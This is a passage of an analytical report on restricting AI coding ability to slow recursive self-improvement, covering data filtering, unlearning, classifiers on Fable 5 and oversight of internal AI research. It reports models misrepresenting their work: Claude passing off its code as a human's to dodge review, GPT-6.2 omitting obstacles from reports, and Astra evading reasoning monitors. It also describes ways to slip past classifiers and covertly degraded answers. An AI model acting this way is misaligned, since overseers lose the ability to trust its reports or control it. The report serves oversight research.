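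That score of zero is not conclusive, because a model this small programs badly whatever data it was trained on. In another comparison, a model whose training included code scored 12 times as high on programming as a text-only model that had trained for longer. The text-only model could therefore program a little, since its score must have been above zero.

Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) used larger models in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*. They removed standalone programs from a collection of about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) and replaced them with more of everything else. But they kept material that mixes code with explanations, such as notebooks and question-and-answer pages. The table gives percentage scores for models with one billion and five billion parameters.

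| Test | 1B, with code | 1B, without | 5B, with code | 5B, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short Python problems) | 24.4 | 2.4 | 48.8 | 25.0 |
| MBPP (simple Python problems) | 19.2 | 4.0 | 42.7 | 20.1 |
| MultiPL-E (several programming languages) | 14.9 | 2.4 | 28.8 | 9.1 |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 22.8 | 25.6 | 38.0 | 45.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 27.0 | 29.6 | 64.6 | 63.1 |
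| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 33.9 | 39.5 | 52.0 | 53.8 |

The smaller model lost nearly all its programming skill, but the larger one kept about half of its HumanEval score and solved a quarter of the problems, not far below Codex's 28.8% in 2021. A frontier model is far larger and might learn much more from the same remaining data, though two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

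A developer could also drop the mixed material. This would come closer to producing a model that can't program, but it might remove some of the text that helps a model reason.

### What else code teaches a model

Aryabumi and colleagues found that including code in the training data improved other abilities as well as programming. Their best recipe trained a model on equal amounts of code and text, then on 90% text and 10% code. Compared with the text-only model, it scored 8.2% higher in natural-language reasoning and 4.2% higher in world knowledge. These are relative gains, so a reasoning score of 50 would become about 54.

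The benefit was smaller when the mixture stayed the same throughout training. A model trained on one-quarter code did 3.4% better at reasoning than one trained on none, but 3.4% worse on world knowledge. At three-quarters code, the loss in knowledge reached 31%. Going by these figures, leaving out code makes a model only modestly worse at reasoning.

*On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) lists other studies that report that training on code improves reasoning, across different tasks and model sizes. Zhao and colleagues disagree. Without standalone code, their models did better on most knowledge tests and slightly better overall in mathematics, where results were mixed. They suggest that earlier studies partly measured the effect of ordinary text mixed in with the code. Aryabumi and colleagues, for example, counted web formats such as HTML and Markdown as code, and these often contain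 ordinary text.

This explanation is plausible, but Zhao and colleagues always replaced the missing code with more of the other text. A company that has already used nearly all the good text it can find would have nothing comparable to replace the code with. Their results are therefore better evidence that including code leaves less room for other data than that code itself does harm.

*How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance* tests both replacing text with code and adding code on top of the text. Code helped with tasks that have structured answers, such as arithmetic, and hurt performance on purely linguistic tasks and world knowledge. *The Magic Correlations* (2026), which varied the share of code between 25% and 45%, found gains on some science and social reasoning questions but losses in reasoning about the physical world. It warns that such results may not carry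 over to larger models. The effect on frontier models could therefore be larger or smaller than these figures.

Removing code from a model's training data to prevent self-improvement might also make the model worse at using tools, even for tasks like booking meetings. To use a tool, a model typically writes a short structured message full of braces, colons and quotation marks. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) argues that models learn this format from code because such sequences are rare in prose but common in code, where they must be well formed. The argument is based on small models, and a developer could presumably teach the format separately.

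### How well a filtered model stays ignorant

Filtering a subject out of the training data is of little use if someone can quickly teach it to the model afterwards. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* with knowledge related to biological weapons. They searched the training documents for listed terms such as "pathogen", then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their strict filter removed every document with at least two of these terms, or 8.4% of the pretraining documents. A milder filter, used for the last part of training, sent such documents to a classifier for a second check.

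The filtered models did no better than chance on biothreat questions that didn't show them the possible answers, and their performance in other subjects didn't noticeably decline. When O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach the knowledge back, the models withstood 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of biology text. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps.

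Still, the retraining took about 17 hours on two chips, which O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge is not very much in absolute terms. They expect an attacker to have more trouble finding good text, since the data and tests they used cost over $200,000 to make, and really dangerous material would be harder to get.

Anyone with a code-free model's parameters and enough chips could start teaching the model to program, because code is easy to find. Aryabumi and colleagues had 139 billion tokens of openly licensed code left after quality checks, more than 450 times the amount of biology text in that retraining.

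The company that built a filtered model has the best means of teaching it to code. O'Brien and colleagues wanted to protect models from outsiders who download them, but recursive self-improvement happens inside AI companies, which have the chips, the data and a reason to use them. Filtering would not prevent a company from changing its mind and adding coding ability later, but it would make this more expensive, perhaps by the cost of a new training run.

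Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that removing individual tokens from training data suppressed a subject more strongly than removing whole documents. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, in models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute, compared with 1/30 for document filtering. On medical exam questions, it scored about as well as random guessing.

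The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging for filtering frontier models. This is consistent with the skill that remained in Zhao and colleagues' larger model, because they had deliberately kept the mixed material. *DETER* (2026) instead uses the unwanted text during pretraining to make the subject harder to learn later. If that works for code, it could address the most important weakness here, but the method targets knowledge of particular domains.

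Filtering also can't stop a model from using information it receives later. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered biothreat questions well when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. A code-free model might similarly make some progress with a programming manual, though writing a working program takes more than finding an answer in a passage.

### Why code is harder to remove than biology

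Code typically makes up 10% to 30% of the text used to train general-purpose models, according to Zhao and colleagues. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the data, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness. Programming is precise knowledge, but a model can learn it from an enormous number of sources, so it fits neither description.

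Much of this code appears inside ordinary text. A forum answer may contain three lines of code, and a physics lecture may include a short simulation. Rathi and Radford point out that GPT-2 picked up basic French although its training documents were in English, because some of them contained a few French phrases. Token filtering could handle this well in principle, since it can remove the three lines and keep the rest of the page. But a tutorial may explain in plain words what a loop does, and it isn't obvious whether the filter should remove that explanation too.

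Programming also overlaps with mathematics and logic. In Zhao and colleagues' main experiment, adding mathematical text raised scores on two competitive-programming tests by 37% and 11%. The effect didn't appear in their five-billion-parameter model, which scored very low on both tests anyway, so this is only weak evidence that training on mathematics improves programming ability.

They have better evidence that a filter would confuse the two. They trained a classifier to recognise code, using 200,000 samples each of code and ordinary text, then ran it on their mathematical documents. It picked out derivations with clear steps, subgoals and checks. When they increased the share of such documents without increasing the total amount of mathematics, scores in mathematics rose by about 18% on average. A developer who used the same classifier to delete code would therefore also delete some of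 the most valuable mathematical text. A better classifier could avoid many of these mistakes, but somebody would still have to decide whether an algorithm written out in words counts as code.

### Leaving coding out of later training

A cheaper option is to pretrain on the usual text, including code, but omit worked programming examples and reinforcement learning on coding tasks from later training. The ability of today's models to work autonomously for long sessions would probably decline most, because it depends heavily on that later training.

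But much coding skill would remain. Zhao and colleagues' five-billion-parameter model solved 49% of HumanEval from pretraining alone, well above Codex's score. Rathi and Radford describe pretraining as giving models capabilities almost indiscriminately, and later training as making those capabilities usable. On that view, a model that had skipped coding practice would still have most of the capabilities it needs to code, and someone could bring them out with fairly little extra training.

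Leaving code out of training would also affect a model's other abilities. Aryabumi and colleagues tested the effect of including code in the last part of pretraining, when developers use their best data. With 20% code in this phase, reasoning improved by 3.6% and world knowledge by 10.1%. Without code, knowledge improved by only 3.1% and reasoning didn't improve. Public evidence doesn't show how much coding practice in reinforcement learning helps frontier models with other kinds of reasoning.

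### Removing the skill from a finished model

Developers could also train a normal model and then try to remove its coding ability, which researchers call unlearning. This appears to work surprisingly well. *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent* (2026) identifies a small region of parameters that coding depends on. Deleting it reduced the HumanEval scores of three models to zero, while deleting the same number of other parameters of similar magnitude did not. The models still did almost as well on common-sense questions. Their uncertainty about the next word in ordinary text increased but less than doubled. An increase of that size may be acceptable in an experiment but would make a product seriously worse.

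A model that scores zero on coding may also still have the knowledge. *Dissecting Language Models* (2024) deleted the parts of a model that were most active on code, and raised the question of whether this removed an understanding of programming or only the ability to respond to prompts that look like code. Retraining would be a good test, since a model that recovers quickly must have kept most of what it knew, but the study left that out because of the cost.

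Tests in other subjects give little reason for optimism. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found that retraining on about half a million tokens mostly reversed one unlearning method, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models had withstood 600 times as much retraining. *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models* (2024) found that when a model is trained to fail at some examples of a task, the effect on other examples varies widely by task. A developer might therefore remove a model's ability to solve the test problems but leave much of its ability to solve others.

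### Confining the skill to a removable part

A compromise is to let the model learn to program but store the skill in parameters the developer can switch off. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to control which parameters learn from which data. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a related method that sets the parameters holding the unwanted knowledge to zero after training.

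Roland and colleagues add small modules to each layer of a model, one for each restricted subject. The output of a layer is

h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

Here h_in is the input to the layer, E₁ is the shared core and the other E's are the modules. Each m is a switch set to 1 or 0, and the core's switch is always 1. For example, virology papers always update the virology module during training, but they update the core only some of the time. Setting the module's switch to 0 after training removes most of the model's virology knowledge, so one training run can replace several runs on differently filtered data.

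One of their restricted subjects was Lisp, a fairly rare programming language. They removed it while the core still learned from many other languages. This is the closest these modular methods have come to removing coding ability, but removing Lisp is much easier than removing all programming, because a model without its Lisp module still knows what functions and loops are. Their main results also average Lisp with virology, nuclear physics and cybersecurity.

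Overall, the modules worked about as well as filtering in models with up to five billion parameters. They worked better than filtering when half the training data had no labels, which would be useful for code because nobody could label all of it. Roland and colleagues warn that when the unwanted skill overlaps too much with the wanted ones, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly by any method. They also haven't tested how well the modules work after later training, where modern models get much of their coding ability.

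The switch is convenient for a company that wants to sell a model without coding ability to some customers and a complete one to others. It offers little protection against self-improvement within the company, because the company can restore the coding ability immediately by turning the switch back on.

### Taking away the tools

The remaining option is to leave the model as it is but not let it run code. The model could still write a program, but it couldn't see the error message, fix the mistake and try again. Test results already made a large difference for Codex, and today's agents depend even more on this feedback. The rise in Anthropic's code output began when Claude became able to run code, and removing that ability would probably undo much of the gain without making the model worse at anything else.

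It is also the easiest restriction to undo. A person can copy the program, run it and paste the error back. Any programmer who can send text to the model and read its replies through code can write a harness that does this automatically. Tegmark's list also ruled out a public API. That ban would keep outsiders from automating the process, but the developer's own engineers would still have access.

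### Removing knowledge of machine learning instead

A narrower proposal would keep a model's general programming ability but remove its knowledge of how to build AI. The developer would filter machine-learning papers, textbooks, discussions and the code of training systems out of the training data. The model could still do ordinary programming, such as repairing a shop's website, so this version would avoid most of the economic cost of a ban on coding.

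No published experiment appears to have removed a model's knowledge of machine learning while keeping its programming ability. The nearest parallel is Rathi and Radford's work, in which models lost medical knowledge without noticeable damage to their knowledge of biology. Medicine relates to biology somewhat as machine learning relates to programming and statistics. Knowledge of machine learning also comes from a smaller and more recognisable set of documents than programming does, so by O'Brien and colleagues' reasoning it should be a better target for filtering.

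The skills needed to build AI are still hard to separate from those used in other work. Engineers who design bridges also use the mathematics behind training a network, and much of running thousands of chips is ordinary software engineering. *UNBIND* (2026), which tries to make models forget particular pieces of code, describes the same difficulty on a small scale. Unwanted programs share patterns with wanted ones, so suppressing the former can damage the latter.

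A model with this gap could still contribute a lot to AI research. It could clean data, speed up serving code and find bugs in a training program, while people supplied the knowledge of machine learning. An engineer could also give it the relevant papers, and O'Brien and colleagues' results suggest that it would use them. The restriction would therefore hinder autonomous self-improvement more than the assisted kind that companies practise now.

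Much of the harm would fall on safety research, because studying how a model works inside, testing it for dangerous behaviour and training one model to supervise another are all machine learning. The nine Claude agents that worked on supervising stronger models could hardly have done so without knowing machine learning. Universities, small nonprofits and government evaluators would lose the most, because they depend on models that companies release. A company could filter its public models but keep an unfiltered one for its own research, which would continue as before while outsiders became less able to check it.

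Modules like Roland and colleagues' might reduce this cost, because a company could switch on the machine-learning module only for approved safety researchers. O'Brien and colleagues similarly suggest, for biology, a filtered model that can look up sensitive material only when a trusted person is using it. But whoever approves access would still have to find out what the researchers do with it.

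## Whether a model that codes can be kept from AI research

A developer can also leave a model's coding ability intact and restrict what people use it for. Anthropic tried this in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, which would write almost any software except software for building competing models. This was apparently the first large public trial of such a restriction. The hidden version of the restriction lasted about two days.

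### What Anthropic restricted

On 9 June, Anthropic released one model in two configurations: Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, and Fable 5, for everyone else. Both have the same parameters, but Fable 5 came with extra classifiers. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's tests and safeguards, these classifiers screened for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by training another one on its answers, and work that would accelerate frontier AI development.

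The card gives three examples of restricted AI development: building pretraining pipelines (the systems that prepare text and feed it to a new model), building the infrastructure that spreads training over many chips, and designing the chips themselves. Anthropic expected the vast majority of AI research to be unaffected. A student training a small model or a bank adding a chatbot to its website would presumably have noticed no change.

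The original *System Card* justified the limit by citing "the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development" and linked to an article that discussed recursive self-improvement. It added that Anthropic's terms of service already forbade using Claude to develop competing models, and that enforcing this rule would avoid helping the developers most willing to break it.

Yet in the same card, Anthropic concluded that the model was not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers, and that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of the company's pace. So Anthropic was restricting its customers before the model had reached the company's own threshold for automated research. This is defensible as a precaution, because a model can speed up AI research long before it can do the research alone.

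### How the hidden version worked

Fable 5 openly passed flagged requests about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model. It still answered those about frontier AI development, but Anthropic made the answers worse without telling the user. Willison (2026) quotes the three methods named in the model's card.

Prompt modification changes the text of a request before the model reads it, for instance by adding an instruction. A steering vector changes the numbers inside the model while it works. If h is the list of numbers that represents the text at some layer of the model, steering replaces it with

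h′ = h + αv

where v is a fixed direction associated with some behaviour and α sets the strength of the push. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of extra parameters that alter how the model behaves, which a company could switch on only for flagged requests.

Anthropic estimated that these interventions would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and that fewer than 0.1% of organisations would account for most of the affected traffic. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes a further assurance that Claude would "still respond helpfully" and that little would change apart from its effectiveness at developing frontier models, which is a large exception for anyone developing one.

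In a statement that Willison reproduces, the company later said it had hidden the limit because users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. The company said a hidden safeguard can have a narrower target and still work, with very few false alarms.

Some made-up numbers show why probing matters. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of forbidden requests, and each rewording of a request gets an independent chance. A user who sees the refusals and tries ten wordings then gets at least one through with probability

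1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

In practice the chances wouldn't be independent, since a classifier that detects the topic would probably catch most rewordings too. But a user who doesn't know about the limit has no reason to reword a request.

### The objections

The backlash began within hours. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) reported complaints from open-source researchers and from safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, said it was "appalling" to lose access to the best models in an underhand way, and called the policy anti-science and therefore anti-safety.

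The secrecy did more harm than a refusal would have. A researcher who gets a refusal can use another tool, but one who gets a deliberately poor answer may blame the idea, the data or their own code, and lose days looking for a fault that isn't there. Outside testers measuring how much Fable 5 speeds up AI research might also have tested the weakened version and underestimated the risk.

It also fit poorly with another part of the card, which lists "undermining R&D within other high-resource AI developers" among the ways a misaligned model might cause a catastrophe. Anthropic had now deliberately given its model a mild form of that behaviour. Customers have little way to tell whether the developer chose a secret handicap or the model acquired it by itself.

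Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, objected that the limits would hold back research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease. As written, the policy wouldn't do that, because a cancer researcher rarely needs to build a pretraining pipeline for a frontier language model. But some train large models on biological data with much the same code. Fable 5 also had separate biology classifiers. Neyshabur also argued more broadly that concentrating these capabilities in a few companies slows down science.

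Others suspected a commercial motive. Dean Ball, then at the Foundation for American Innovation, wrote that "secret sabotage" greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Anthropic had filed to go public just over a week earlier, and it called the measures "competitive use safeguards" in one heading of its own card. Mowshowitz thought the motives were probably mixed, and that Anthropic had legitimate reasons either way for not wanting others to build frontier models with Fable. That seems fair. A company may reasonably decline to help its competitors, but declining shouldn't earn it much credit for safety.

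Willison found the talk of recursive self-improvement "pretty science-fiction". That was too dismissive even in June, when there was already some evidence that AI was speeding up AI research, although people disagreed about how much. He was more convincing when he complained that the model was corrupting its replies to slow down work that might conflict with Anthropic's goals.

### The reversal, and what stayed

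On 10 June, the day after the release, Anthropic told Fortune that it would make the limit visible. A spokesperson apologised and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff." The company published a revised card on 11 June. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals, which it did not do.

In the revised version, Anthropic's apps send a flagged request to the latest Claude Opus model, at that time Opus 4.8, and tell the user. Programmers who use Fable 5 through the API get a refusal with a stated reason by default, but they can choose to have an Opus model answer instead. An agent in the middle of a long job could therefore stop unless its owner had planned for refusals.

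Anthropic also changed its stated reason. In the revised passage, it puts more weight on the danger that other developers might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards, and says it remains uncertain how severe the risks of a faster pace are.

Openness had a drawback. Anthropic said it had favoured coverage over precision to launch quickly, and warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined the company, thought the safeguards in general were "a little too trigger-happy".

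The visible limit is also weaker than it may sound. Opus 4.8 did all the programming in the shadow evaluations and can already build most of a training pipeline. A customer whose request triggers the classifier in the app loses only the difference between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. If Fable 5 would have made the work twice as fast and Opus 4.8 makes it 1.7 times as fast, the limit adds about 18% to the time the customer needs.

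There was little time to learn how well the limit on AI development worked. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page, records that a US export-control directive led to the suspension of access to both models on 12 June. Anthropic released their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, in September. The executive summary of the September *System Card* again describes extra safeguards for general users and names biology and cybersecurity as examples. The June summary gave the same two examples while the limit on AI development was in force, so the omission of AI development in September doesn't show that Anthropic had dropped the limit. Customers who do AI development would be better served if Anthropic stated explicitly with every new model whether the limit applies.

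### Requests that look alike

A classifier has to judge a request mostly by its text, and the text may not reveal what the work is for.

| Ordinary request | Similar request in frontier AI development | What would tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Make a graphics routine for a video game run faster | Make a routine in a model's training run faster on the same chip | What the routine is for |
| Spread a weather simulation over 1,000 chips | Spread a training run over 1,000 chips | The program that will run |
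| Remove duplicate pages from a web archive for a search engine | Remove duplicate pages from a model's training text | Where the pages go next |
| Design a low-power chip that recognises faces at a front door | Design a chip for training large models | The chip's size and memory |
| Find out why a student's small language model stops learning | Find out why a frontier model stops learning | The scale of the run |

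The graphics example is probably the hardest, because a customer can give Claude only the slow piece of code, a test for correct results and a target speed. AlphaEvolve needed little more than this to speed up Gemini's training. In the last example, the two programs could be identical except for one line in a settings file that Claude never sees.

More context helps a classifier recognize AI research. It could read the whole conversation and the attached files, and an agent working inside a project usually sees enough to guess the project's purpose. But a company that wants to get around the limit can rename its files and send the work in small pieces. Honest customers are more likely to explain what they are doing, so they may trigger the classifier more often than those who hide it.

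Splitting up the work takes effort, however, because an engineer has to divide the project, remove the revealing parts and put the answers back together. An agent that runs a project for days needs access to most of it at once. So a customer limit probably interferes more with autonomous AI research than with an engineer who asks for help with one function at a time.

Safety research is also hard to separate from frontier development, however much context a classifier has. Testing whether a training method makes models deceptive requires building a training pipeline, so a request for help with it would technically be a request for frontier development. The classifier could allow it only if Anthropic first decided which researchers to trust.

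### Why most flags could be wrong

Even an accurate classifier makes many mistakes when it looks for something rare. Suppose 300 requests in every million are forbidden, the classifier catches 90% of them, and it wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Then it produces

0.9 × 300 = 270 correct flags

0.001 × 999,700 ≈ 1,000 wrong flags

Only 270 of about 1,270 flags, or 21%, are correct. The classifier is right about 99.9% of permitted requests, and still roughly four out of five people it stops have done nothing wrong. Improving the catch rate barely helps, because even a perfect one would add only 30 correct flags. The false-alarm rate makes much more difference:

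| False-alarm rate | Wrong flags per million requests | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 21% |
| 0.03% | 300 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 73% |

These figures are assumptions. The 300 matches Anthropic's 0.03%, but Anthropic was estimating all the traffic its interventions would affect, presumably including requests flagged by mistake. If that estimate was right, the hidden classifier flagged 300 requests per million in total, compared with 1,270 in the example, and its false-alarm rate was below 0.03%. This fits Anthropic's claim that the hidden version could be narrower.

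A thousand wrong flags per million requests would be concentrated among certain customers. If 1% of all requests concern permitted machine-learning work, and nearly all the mistakes happen there, then the classifier wrongly flags about 1,000 of those 10,000 requests, or one in ten. That is a serious nuisance for a university group, especially if each flag stops an agent.

A company can reduce false alarms by considering who is asking. If all the forbidden requests came from a few organisations that together send 1% of the traffic, and the classifier checked only those organisations, it would still make 270 correct flags but only about ten wrong ones at the same false-alarm rate. The real number of wrong flags would be higher, because such organisations also do a lot of permitted work that resembles the forbidden kind. A developer that wanted to avoid the checks could open accounts under other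 names, so this approach would require Anthropic to verify its customers' identities.

### OpenAI's course with GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 together with a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Astra is the first released model that OpenAI rates High for AI self-improvement. Sol did not reach that level, and OpenAI had reported that none of its earlier GPT-5.6 models did either. Mowshowitz praised the company for admitting the rating.

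OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) bases the rating on a set of evaluations designed for the High level, with further assessments for information. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Sol comes within half a point of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark, at about a fifth of the cost. The two models got different ratings for self-improvement even though they program almost equally well by this measure. One benchmark may miss differences that show up in longer projects, but the comparison is some evidence that a limit based on coding scores would fail to separate models that should be treated differently.

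The safeguards that came with the rating apply mainly inside OpenAI. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that before letting more staff use Astra in Codex, OpenAI tested the model's behaviour, improved the isolation of its research environments and built Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them. For the earlier GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had introduced monitoring of everything the model did, including its written reasoning, and an alignment test that could block internal use. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had also paused training of its most capable models and resumed only after cutting off their internet access.

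These measures are substantial, but they are meant to stop misuse by people and unauthorised actions by the model. A researcher's request for Astra to help design its successor involves neither. Control Room could in principle enforce a limit on such work, since it can monitor and stop tasks, but OpenAI would first have to decide that some authorised research should not go ahead.

OpenAI tightened its limits on customers' use of its models for cybersecurity and conceded that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. It also made its models harder to copy. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an internal test in which attackers tried to recover a model's hidden reasoning, which is valuable for training other models. They succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2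 Astra.

OpenAI does not appear to have limited ordinary requests for help with AI research. A customer can presumably still ask GPT-6.2 Astra, which costs $40 per million output tokens, to improve a training pipeline. That undermines any such limit at Anthropic, because a developer that Claude turns away can go to a competitor whose model is about as good. A limit on customers would have to cover all the leading models to slow anyone down much.

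### The developer's own use

Even then, a limit on customers wouldn't cover the companies that make the models. The *System Card* for Fable 5 describes how Anthropic's own staff used Mythos 5, for example to investigate a new way to steer a model and to strengthen an evaluation pipeline from a single prompt. Recursive self-improvement would most likely start with this kind of internal work. Howard's alternative would have restricted the leading company instead. Anthropic could use any lead it gains from limiting its customers to slow down safely, but nothing in the Fable 5 policy committed it to do so.

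Customer limits still have some effect, because companies also speed each other up. In the example from Burtsev's model, spillovers brought two companies' combined reproduction number to 1.1. Halving the spillovers would reduce it to 0.95, just below the threshold of 1. But a classifier can't stop spillovers through publications and departing staff, and customer limits don't help with a company whose reproduction number exceeds 1 without spillovers.

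EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) mentions a court complaint by California nonprofits against five groups of AI developers. The nonprofits want to bar more capable systems and to bar AI from autonomously conducting or directing research into them. The second ban would apply to a company's internal use of AI, regardless of what it sells to customers. To enforce it, a court would need to know what AI systems do inside the companies.

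### What limits on internal use would need

Detecting AI research is easy inside an AI company because so much of the work there is AI research, which mostly removes the base-rate problem. The company instead needs a rule about which research is allowed and how much of it people must direct, and records that let someone check whether the rule is followed.

Logs are the obvious starting point. For each experiment, they would have to record who proposed it, who approved it, which agents worked on it and whether the result went into the next model. Recording approvals alone would not be enough, since a manager can approve 50 experiments in a minute. The time spent on each approval, and how often people reject or change a proposal, would be better evidence of who is in charge.

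The logs also can't depend on what the agents report. The Fable 5 card describes a case in which Claude tried to pass off its own code as a human's to avoid a second review. Infobae relays OpenAI's finding that the GPT-6.2 models more often omit obstacles from the reports they write on their work. Mowshowitz notes that Astra evades monitoring of its reasoning better than its predecessor in some tests. The systems that store code and assign chips should therefore keep the records themselves, out of the agents' reach.

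A company that writes, stores and interprets its own logs is still judging itself. Outside evaluators would need access to unreleased models and internal records, permission to interview staff, and the right to report a violation without the company's consent. They wouldn't have to read everything. If 2% of experiments went ahead without real human direction, a random sample of 150 would include at least one of them with probability

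1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 95%

The sample has to be random, though, and the company must not choose it. The evaluators would also need enough expertise to recognise when someone approved an experiment without understanding it, and they might have to interview that person in each case.

Records of computing power would help to catch work that is missing from the logs. Imagine a company with 100,000 chips that run all month, which makes 72 million chip-hours, while its logged experiments and services account for 60 million. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the missing 12 million chip-hours amount to

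12,000,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations

That is about 17 times the size of the largest training run MIRI's proposed agreement would allow. Idle time or failed jobs would explain some of the gap, but an evaluator would know to ask about it. Chips are easier to count than ideas, and an agent or manager who wanted to hide a large project would have to falsify the data centre's records as well as the research logs.

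Compute records are much less useful for small projects. An agent could use a few thousand chip-hours on an experiment that leads to a much better training method, and nothing in the totals would look unusual. Evaluators also can't use the records to distinguish safety research from capability work when both involve training the same models. To settle those cases, they would have to read the logs and talk to the people who ran the experiments, and a company might launch hundreds of experiments a day.

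## How far AI coding has spread and what a restriction could still change

Most programmers already work with AI every day, and some people conclude that it is too late to restrict AI coding. They argue that people now depend on it, that nobody can recall models that have already been released, and that any country or company that abstains will fall behind. All three claims are partly true, but they count against some restrictions much more than others.

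### How many programmers use AI

The highest figures come from JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), which surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July. It found that 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% daily. JetBrains sells such tools, so it has an interest in high numbers, but it weighted the sample by region and by familiarity with its own products.

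Developers also change tools quickly. Between January and the summer, the share of developers using Claude Code rose from 18% to 39% and the share using OpenAI's Codex rose from 3% to 16%, while Cursor's share fell from 18% to 12%. If one company stopped its model from coding, most of its users would probably move to a competitor within weeks.

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, found lower figures in its own 2026 survey. Of the 17,464 people who answered the question on AI use, 65.9% said they used coding assistants or agents, according to Libnanews' *Developers*. TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* adds that 17.2% of developers used no AI tools.

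Part of the difference may come from who answered. Stack Overflow recruits volunteers mainly through its website, blog and email list, and Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) warns that they may not represent developers worldwide. Stack Overflow also changed the question this year, so its annual figures don't form a reliable trend. Still, its shorter April poll points to rapid growth. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 37% were using agents at work daily, up from 14% in 2025.

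Developers who use AI every day may still be able to work without it. ITmedia's *コードの8割をAIに任せる時代に突入？* reports a JetBrains survey in which developers said agents had entirely written about 47% of their work code on average. About one in five wrote no code without AI. These developers would have the most trouble with a ban, although many presumably could still program by hand. Senior developers were more likely than juniors to leave over 80% of their code to agents, so heavy use is not mainly a sign that people never learned to program.

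Dependence on coding agents may grow as new software replaces old. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) cites studies that put adoption in early 2026 at close to 30% of GitHub projects overall, but 76% of new ones. People managed the older projects without agents before and could do so again, but some of the newer ones have never had a maintainer who knew the code well.

### What programmers would lose

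The amount of code that AI writes is a poor guide to what would be lost under a ban. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub to see how much of the extra code written with AI ended up in finished software. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately.

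They studied autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that complete a task alone. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three. The last column is a simple calculation of how far each measure would fall if the whole gain disappeared.

| Measure | Level after adoption, compared with before | Fall if the gain disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times | 94% |
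| Saved sets of changes (commits) | 2.8 times | 64% |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5 times | 60% |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times | 33% |
| Software releases | 1.3 times | 23% |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by the human work that remains. Somebody has to review the changes, decide which ones belong together and prepare a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of only 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort at the next stage, so extra code can hardly replace that effort. In the formula used earlier for labour and chips, with equal weights and human effort fixed at 1, multiplying the code by L raises output to

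(½ + ½L⁻³)^(−1/3)

This never exceeds 2^(1/3), or about 1.26, however much code AI writes. Their own model has several stages and doesn't assume equal weights, but the result is close to the 30% rise in releases.

The extra software has not led to much extra use either. In four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise, although the number of new apps generally did. More of the new apps failed to reach a modest audience. They may be worse, or people may need longer to discover them, and the data are not enough to tell which.

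This was not a randomised trial, and developers may adopt a tool just as they begin a busy project. Demirer and colleagues tried to rule this out by matching people on their activity over the previous 12 weeks and by applying the same method to coding tools without AI. Their study also left out software that companies build for their own use, which can save a lot of money without appearing in an app store. This gap matters more for a decision about restrictions, because AI research code is also mostly internal, so the study provides little evidence of how much a ban would slow an AI company.

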